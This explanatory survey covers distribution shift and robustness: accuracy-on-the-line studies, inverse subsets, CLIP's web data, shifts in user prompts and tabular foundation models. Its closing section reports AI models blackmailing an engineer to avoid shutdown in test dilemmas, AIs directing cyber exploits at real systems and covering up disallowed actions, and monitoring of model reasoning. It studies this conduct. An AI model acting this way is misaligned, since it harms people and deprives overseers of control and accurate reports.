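| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam | New cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

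On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source moved it along the line but not off it. Earlier theory gave no reason to expect a line. It limited the gap between a model's accuracies on the two distributions by some distance between those distributions, and many other patterns would satisfy such a limit.

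If the line held everywhere, robustness would hardly need separate study, because a developer could improve ordinary accuracy and expect shifted accuracy to improve too. The cow and camel example, where the ranking of the classifiers can reverse, would also seem like an oddity.

Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. The relationship was much weaker when the shift came from adding Gaussian noise, and it mostly disappeared on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in slides from a hospital not included in training. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (random guessing) to 95% on the new one. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strong data augmentation reduced it, which fits the idea that many models had relied on how particular hospitals stain and photograph their slides.

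### Datasets where better models do worse

A scattered plot shows a weak correlation, which is different from a negative one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for real cases where higher accuracy on familiar data goes with lower accuracy on shifted data.

They took ten networks that others had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all of the ten networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was faint because ordinary training produced such similar models. It became clear when they trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty that pushed the layers to rely on different features. Some of the resulting models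 were worse on familiar hospitals and better on the new one than any model trained with ERM.

When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten networks in one plot and kept only the ERM models retrained for ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on shifted data, as in an earlier large study that had reported no inverse patterns. Teney and colleagues argue that such studies looked at too narrow a selection of models.

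The cow and camel example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weaker version of classifier A, trained on less data, is 90% accurate on usual pairings and 50% accurate on unusual ones. When m, the share of unusual pairings, rises from 0.1 to 0.5, its accuracy falls from 86.0% to 70.0%, while A's falls from 94.2% to 79.0%. A study that included only strong and weak versions of A would find accuracy on the line. The study would need to include a model like B to show that a model that is less accurate before the shift can be more accurate after it, and ERM gives no reason to choose B.

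Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns on four of five further datasets. In one, a model sorts abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories and is tested on abstracts from a later period than its training data. Another is Waterbirds, where the result is less surprising because its designers built in the misleading backgrounds. These experiments establish that inverse patterns occur in real data, but not how often, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. The conflict between the two accuracies can be avoided. The best published methods for Camelyon17 use extra knowledge about the task, and they beat all of these models on both familiar and new hospitals.

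Developers are usually advised to keep the model version with the highest accuracy on held-out training data. When models with higher accuracy on this data tend to have lower accuracy after the shift, this rule discards the ones that would have done best, and a benchmark study that uses it will miss them.

A downward slope can have causes other than spurious features. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

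### Searching a test set for inverse subsets

Accuracy on a whole test set can follow the line even when accuracy on many of its examples does not. In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) measured how the chance of a correct answer on individual pictures changes as models get better overall. For most kinds of picture it rises or stays the same, but for some it falls. They collected 1,000 pictures of the kind where it falls from CINIC-10 into a test set called CIFAR-10-Neg. As ordinary models improved by 20 points on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on this set fell by nearly 20 points.

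Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, turned this into a systematic search called OODSelect. Its purpose is to find the subset of a shifted test set, of a given size S, on which better models do worst relative to weaker ones:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data. Record each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training sources, and whether it is right on each shifted example.
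2. Give every shifted example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between the two accuracies, across models, as low as possible, with a penalty that keeps the total weight close to S.
3. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

The most striking result concerns chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the shifted test set was a fifth collection, from another institution. Over all 71,433 test images the correlation was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, about three quarters of the images, it was −0.60. (A more detailed table in the same paper gives −0.46 for a subset of that size.)

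Better models can be less accurate on three quarters of a test set and still be more accurate on the whole set if they gain enough on the remaining 16,433 images. For every point of accuracy they lose on the large subset, they must gain more than 3.3 points on the remainder. A correlation gives the direction and consistency of a trend but not its steepness, so −0.60 could go with a large loss of accuracy or a slight one.

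The difficulty of the selected examples should not by itself make the correlation negative, even if their labels are wrong. If every model fails on an example, that example cannot separate good models from bad ones, so the correlation should be near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues checked this by also selecting the examples that models misclassified most often. They also selected examples at random, and the correlation usually stayed strongly positive. The table uses the more detailed figures and shows the largest subset they report for each test set with a correlation of −0.3 or below.

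| Shifted test set | All examples | Size of subset | OODSelect subset | Same, using ranks | Hardest examples, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
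| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. The rank column uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models cannot dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions hold under this check, but the sign of the correlation changes for hospital 5 and PACS. For VLCS and Terra Incognita, the hardest examples give correlations nearly as low as the OODSelect subset, and the differences are within the margin of error, so difficulty could still explain those results. Chest X-rays and CivilComments pass both checks, and the X-ray result is clearer for smaller subsets. With 10,000 images, the correlation was −0.99 for the OODSelect subset and −0.37 for the hardest images.

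### Are such subsets always there to be found?

A serious objection is that a search over tens of thousands of examples is bound to find some pattern by chance. Suppose 1,000 models answer 10,000 questions by tossing coins. Some questions will happen to favour the models with lower accuracy on the training sources. If we keep only those questions, about half of the total, the correlation between accuracy on them and accuracy on the training sources will be about −0.87.

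The results on held-out models rebut this version of the objection. In the coin-tossing case, the correlation would be around zero on new models, because the pattern in the old ones was accidental. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of their models for the search, 20% to choose settings and 20% for the reported correlations, which were still negative. In a stricter test, they used different families of networks for the search and the final measurement. This changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion, at least for the X-rays, the example they show.

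However, the experiment held out only models and used the same images throughout. It shows that new models will tend to fail on these particular X-rays, but not how to recognise such X-rays in new patients, or that any hospital sees mainly patients of this kind. OODSelect picks examples one at a time, much as the adversary does in CVaR, and the resulting set need not correspond to a plausible Q.

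A description of the subsets would help, but attempts to produce one have had modest results. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a condition recorded as "Pleural Other", compared with 61% in the full test set, and sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe what set the selected photographs apart in other datasets and got phrases such as "extreme weather conditions", but they judge the method unreliable. They also point out that networks can use features that people cannot perceive, in which case no description may exist.

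An inverse subset does not require a distribution shift either. Kaplun and colleagues found pictures in ImageNet's own validation set on which better models do worse. One shows a Dalmatian with a football, and only the better models classify it as a football. The label is ambiguous in that case, but ambiguity does not explain every case. In the cow and camel example, the unusual pairings in the *training* distribution are an inverse subset, because A is more accurate than B overall but less accurate on those pairings.

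The search shows that average accuracy can rise while accuracy on a large and stable part of the test set falls. Accuracy on the line therefore does not imply that spurious correlations are absent. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the line "can be an artifact" of combining dissimilar examples, and the table supports that claim.

### When a shift reveals spurious features

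*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025; also presented at ICLR 2026) questions the benchmarks themselves. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in words: the spurious correlation must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

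The "weak enough" condition matters because a benchmark that doesn't meet it can reward the classifier that relies more on the background. In the cow and camel example, a test set with m = 0.2 contains a real shift and a real spurious correlation, but A, which relies more on the background, still scores higher than B.

Accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold, so a benchmark that shows it must fail them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified. They used this test to audit leading datasets, including ones from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. The finding would explain why ERM so often comes first on these benchmarks. If using every correlation in the training data also improves accuracy on the test data, a method that discards some of them can only reduce that accuracy.

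The test works in only one direction, because a missing line may have other causes, such as the noisy data that Sanyal and colleagues studied. Whether a dataset follows the line also depends on the models in the plot, so an audit with different models could classify the same data differently. For Camelyon17, Miller and colleagues found wide scatter, Teney and colleagues found downward slopes within single networks, and the 944 models in the OODSelect study gave correlations of 0.80 and 0.99 for the dataset's two test hospitals.

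### Misspecified benchmarks or mild shifts

The audit's findings may mean that the benchmarks leave out the shifts that do harm. They could also mean that the benchmarks are a fair sample of real-world shifts, and that natural shifts are milder than assumed in the theory of spurious correlations.

There is some support for the second reading. According to Teney and colleagues, Mania and Sra attributed the lines to two things: the shifts are mild, so examples are about as common in the test data as in the training data, and a model is seldom right where a more accurate one is wrong. If the more accurate model gets right every example that the weaker one does, changing the proportions of the examples cannot put the weaker one ahead. Zhou and colleagues likewise describe DomainBed's shifts as subtle and spread over many features, unlike the single strong misleading feature in Waterbirds or Colored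 MNIST. Subtle shifts also make it harder for a learner to tell stable features from unstable ones, so specialised methods might fail on DomainBed even if some of its correlations are harmful.

But researchers built these benchmarks from data that were available and had compatible labels, not from a random sample of the shifts that deployed models encounter. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* recounts that the researchers who built a later benchmark, NICO++, measured earlier datasets and found that they covered only a narrow range of shifts. The fact that most of the benchmarks follow the line is therefore weak evidence about how mild natural shifts usually are.

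Whether a dataset is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues want to test whether a method resists spurious correlations, and a dataset where those correlations do no harm is useless for that. But the same dataset is legitimate evidence of how models perform on average under natural shift, and the line is a finding about it. Their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line makes sense for testing resistance to spurious correlations. For estimating average performance, it would mean choosing the data by the result, which would make natural shifts look more harmful than they are. Averaging over the existing benchmarks may err in the other direction by giving too little weight to harmful shifts that nobody has collected.

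One way to choose a test set is to start from the model's intended use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly by looking for a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The patients who most need such a model have no tube yet. The model should therefore be tested on untreated patients, whether or not accuracy on the line holds for them. Choosing this test set requires knowing how hospitals treat a collapsed lung, which can't be learned from a plot of accuracies.

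## Models trained on web-scale data

A test set measures robustness to natural shift only if its data differ from the training data, which is often hard to check when the training data are web-scale. An ImageNet model learns from 1.3 million pictures that anyone can inspect, and very few of them are drawings, so a test set of sketches is clearly a shift. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web and kept the dataset private. Open datasets of similar size are too large for people to look through. The training distribution P is then practically unknown, and a test set intended to be shifted may show conditions that appear many thousands of times in the training data.

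### What made CLIP robust

CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Training adjusts both so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, while mismatched pairs produce dissimilar ones. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the task.

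CLIP was the first clear success on the natural test sets where Taori and colleagues had found that robustness techniques helped little. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP models lose about 6. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports large gains in effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts) and a reduction of up to 75% in the gap between standard and shifted accuracy. It says such gains are to be expected because a model that has not trained on ImageNet should be unable to exploit correlations that hold only there. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP generally did no better than standard models except on natural shifts.

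Effective robustness also means something different for CLIP. For an ImageNet model, it compares accuracy under P with accuracy under Q, but CLIP's training data come from a different distribution than even the ImageNet test set. A small gap in CLIP's accuracy between two test sets could mean that CLIP is robust to the shift between them, or that its training data cover both about equally well.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of the gains: the amount of training data, its distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts in classification, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match pictures with captions. Earlier work, including that of Miller and colleagues, had largely ruled out the amount of data.

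To isolate the effect of captions, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained CLIP models on the pictures with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures with class labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP models from OpenAI's text network, which was trained on OpenAI's full dataset, raised their accuracy but not their effective robustness.

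In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the web pictures but removed nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces robust models. They took a network trained on the pictures alone and fine-tuned it on the 11% whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The fine-tuned network was 35.7% accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training on all the pictures and captions. Its effective robustness was also similar.

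The other two possible causes, prompts and contrastive training, did not explain the robustness either. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and replacing some of a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect. Contrastive training on ImageNet pictures gave little or no effective robustness. The remaining possibility is the training distribution. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) describes the same pattern, in which models trained on any of several web collections were robust but those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not. Fine-tuning the robust models on ImageNet made them less robust, though they remained more robust than ordinary models.

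Fang and colleagues attribute the gains to the greater diversity of web data. Their experiments do not fully establish this, because ImageNet and YFCC also differ in many other ways. Web images may teach a model features that work under new conditions, or they may already include the conditions in the test sets.

### Removing similar pictures, then whole styles

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations by removing pictures from LAION-400M, an open training set of captioned web pictures. About 3.1% of the drawings in the test set ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. Similarity mattered, since a CLIP model was 35% accurate on sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% accurate on duplicated ones.

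The researchers first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million pictures, and added ImageNet's training set. They measured the similarity of two pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produced for them. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training picture and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar to the sketch. The remaining web data were therefore no closer to any test sketch than ImageNet was.

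Removing near copies of the test pictures took 8.3 million pictures out of the training data. A new CLIP model trained on the rest was 44.8% accurate on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score about 14%, so the near copies explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

However, the procedure could delete a sketch of a dog and leave sketches of cats. The researchers noted that CLIP might combine the cat sketches with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog. They did not try to remove all sketches, because it was unclear whether, for example, tattoos or small drawings on objects in photographs should count.

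The same group took up that task a year later in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They hand-labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They counted pictures with fine-grained texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture, such as most sketches, paintings and clip art, as renditions. They then trained classifiers on most of these labels and applied the classifiers to the 200 million pictures.

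With their thresholds set for 98% precision on held-out pictures, the classifiers gave an estimate that at least 7.9% of LAION, or about 16 million pictures, were renditions. Ordinary thresholds gave an estimate of 13.9%. After the deletions, at least 6.4% of the data from the 2023 experiment were still renditions.

They then trained CLIP models on 57 million pictures from different mixtures. The table shows average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed pictures of the wrong type.

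| Training pictures (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on natural pictures | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The ratio between the first and last rows was similar for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so more data of the same kind did not close the gap. The 17.8% figure may slightly overstate generalisation to an unseen style, because at 98% precision the "natural" set would still include about a million pictures of other types.

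Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains, and that their result directly challenges their earlier one. The evidence is strong for renditions. But the models trained only on natural pictures matched the effective robustness of the LAION models on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs, so renditions in the training data do not explain CLIP's gains on those test sets. LAION's photographs may also cover the unusual angles and backgrounds in these test sets, but nobody has removed such photographs and retrained the model.

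The two experiments also differ in what they count as outside P. Deleting near matches makes only the individual test pictures new, so the other experiment deletes renditions to make the style new. If renditions are left in, moving from LAION to a test set of renditions mostly changes how common renditions are. If the test pictures resembled LAION's renditions, no picture would be more than about 13 times as common under Q as under P. Importance weighting and the ratio condition of Aaronson and colleagues require this kind of overlap, and it makes success much less surprising.

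### Training on the shift one cares about

These results fit advice from the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. In *Deep Learning*, the slides for a talk on robustness, Carlini lists two ways to make a model more robust: train on more data, and "train on the distribution shift you care about". The slides then repeat the second item twice. Carlini adds that this is why both adversarial and natural shifts are hard to solve.

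The talk also gives an example of how poorly a standard test can represent the shift that matters. Someone sees a dog in the street, photographs it and asks a classifier for the breed. ImageNet accuracy measures how well the classifier would do if the person instead downloaded the ImageNet test set and classified a random dog from it.

Training on data from the relevant shift can greatly improve accuracy under that shift while barely reducing it elsewhere. In the rendition experiment, replacing 13 million natural pictures with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural pictures by less than a point. But the developer has to include enough of the new data. In the cow and camel example, suppose the model will be used in a place where m, the share of unusual pairings, is 0.5, and the developer adds pictures from that place to the original ones, where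 m is 0.1. ERM switches from classifier A to classifier B only when about a third of the pictures come from the new place. Below that, m in the pooled data stays under 0.23, and A still has the lower training error.

The advice applies only if someone knows the shift and can collect data from it. In that case Q is no longer unknown, and the problem becomes ordinary training and testing on a suitable mixture. The advice doesn't help with a scanner that nobody has built yet. It also doesn't show that training on one shift will help with another, which a general claim of robustness would require.

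### Shifts in what users ask

The prompts that language models receive also change after training, because their users change. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using a framework called LENS. Their data came from WildChat, a collection of a million requests that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. They kept 479,000 English opening prompts and the responses to them.

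They divided the prompts in three ways, which gave 192 combinations of training and test data:

- Time (64 settings): they cut the data into 12 consecutive periods of equal size. A model learned from prompts up to one period and answered prompts from a later one.
- User group (56 settings): they sorted users, identified by anonymised internet addresses, by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. This gave eight groups with enough data.
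- Place (72 settings): they used nine cities, states or regions, including California, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo.

The 192 settings share 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three existing models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each, producing 81 models. For every setting, they also fine-tuned an "oracle" model on prompts from the same period, group or place as the test prompts. Both models then answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

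Text has no short list of variables whose frequencies can be compared, so four measures were used to assess the shift between the training prompts and the new ones. MAUVE turns each prompt into a list of numbers, groups these lists into clusters and compares how often the two sets of prompts fall into each cluster. It is close to 1 for similar sets and close to 0 for very different ones. The Δ-score estimates the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two sets share. Perplexity measures how badly a language model fine-tuned on the training prompts predicts the new ones.

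The table gives averages over the three base models. "Lost" means the judge preferred the oracle's answer. The last row compares random samples of WildChat prompts with each other.

| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
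| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

Models lost an average of 73% of comparisons across all settings. Perplexity was of little use because it was lower between user groups than between random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the base models had been trained on so much text that they assigned a low probability to few prompts.

The abstract describes the 73% as a large drop in performance, but that figure is the share of comparisons the model lost to the oracle. It would be the same whether the oracle's answers on those prompts were slightly better or vastly better. Like the relative regret of Liu and colleagues, the comparison sets a model trained on P against one trained on Q, but it leaves out the size of the difference. It also does not show whether the model answered the new prompts worse than prompts like its training data.

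Excluding ties, the older model lost about 54% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 50% that would mean no difference. The oracle's training data also included the earlier periods, so the two models learned from partly similar prompts. Both the measured shift and the loss rate tended to grow with the gap between training and test periods, which is good evidence that prompts drift and that the drift has some effect.

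The amount of shift does not explain the extreme results for user groups and places. Measured by MAUVE, the user groups differed less than the periods did, yet they had twice the loss rate. Differences in general data quality can't explain the results either, because each group supplied the outside model in some settings and the oracle in others. If one group's data trained better models overall, those models would also win on other groups' prompts, and win rates could not average 1% or 2%.

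The oracles may have seen near copies of the test prompts, as CLIP had seen near copies of the test sketches. Seegmiller and Preum used only unique prompts and kept training and test prompts separate, but they do not mention separating users. They found that people who sent many prompts often reused a template with small changes. A few prolific users may also have written most of the prompts from a place. Two of the sample prompts from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and two from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports. An oracle could then do well by learning the habits of particular people, which would help it serve them but would reveal little about differences between places.

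A simple check would be to train two models on samples from the *same* group, with no users in common, and compare them on prompts from a third sample. Neither model should win much more often than the other. LENS has a random baseline of this kind for the shift measures but not for the loss rates.

The choice of models and judge also limits the findings. GPT-4o judged helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail together, so an oracle might win by matching a preferred format without being more correct. The 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the two smaller ones, but all three are small by current standards, and each training set had only 5,000 to 10,000 prompts. The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model for its own customers, which is the use Seegmiller and Preum emphasise. They are weak evidence about frontier models, which train on far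 more varied prompts.

### Tabular foundation models

Broad pre-training is now also used for tabular data, where ordinary decision trees had been hard to beat. A tabular foundation model trains on a huge number of tables, many of them synthetic and generated from random structural causal models. For a new problem, a developer supplies labelled rows as context, and the model predicts labels for other rows without changing its parameters.

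*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tests nine such models on three tasks from TableShift. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

The drop from familiar to shifted data ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. It was largest for predicting high levels of lead in children's blood, where the training and test households differed in poverty, and smallest for predicting whether people in the American South would vote, using data from other regions. Models that did better on familiar data generally also did better on shifted data, as Gardner and colleagues had found for older methods. However, on the third task, predicting repayment of home-equity credit, two models with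 middling scores on familiar data did best after the shift.

Loza and colleagues conclude that these models have no inherent robustness advantage. The study included no decision trees, so it does not show whether the new models lose more or less performance under shift than these older methods. Its comparison of pre-training on real and synthetic tables is unreliable because the paper groups TabFM with the models trained on real data but also describes TabFM's training data as synthetic. Two models have no results on the voting task because they needed too much memory.

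The two-worlds argument still applies to pre-trained models. Pre-training could improve how a model uses the labelled rows it receives, but those rows still come from P. If an unrecorded factor changes the relationship between records and labels in a new state, the model cannot detect the change from the old state's labelled rows, however many other tables it was trained on.

### Alignment training

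Developers face a similar problem when they train a language model to behave well, because it must also behave well in situations outside its training that they cannot list. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why* that they "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, might misbehave.

Kutasov and colleagues started from fictional dilemmas in which some models did serious harm to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the alignment training for Claude 4 had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. The researchers think that when alignment training does not cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pre-training, including from science fiction about badly behaved machines. In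 one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The obvious remedy was to train on the shift they cared about, so they generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant behaved well. As an alternative, they used conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three tests. A token is a word or part of a word.

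| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the test becomes less useful for detecting a problem that is still there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from the dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

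The advice data generalised better. It looks much less like the test, yet matched the best result on it with a twenty-eighth of the tokens, and the resulting model had the best overall score on an older version of the audit. The quality of the responses was critical. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

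A plausible explanation is that examples of good actions fit many different rules. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone in thousands of similar stories may have learned not to harm people to achieve a goal, or it may have learned only to be careful in stories of that type. Explanations of why an action is wrong give more support to the broader rule. This is a reason to expect better generalisation, but the evidence comes from particular tests and an audit whose situations somebody also had to choose. The percentages are not averages over a defined distribution Π of the situations that Claude will meet.

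Later experience at Anthropic was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude and other AIs have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents are compatible with the earlier experiments, in which *some* kinds of training carried over to *some* new situations. Lindsey writes that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to understand such behaviour and anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

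Lindsey's team has put more effort into catching misbehaviour as it happens, partly by inspecting a model's internal activity. Reading only a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Developers can monitor a model without listing every situation in advance, but they still need evidence that the monitor works in situations unlike those used to build and test it.
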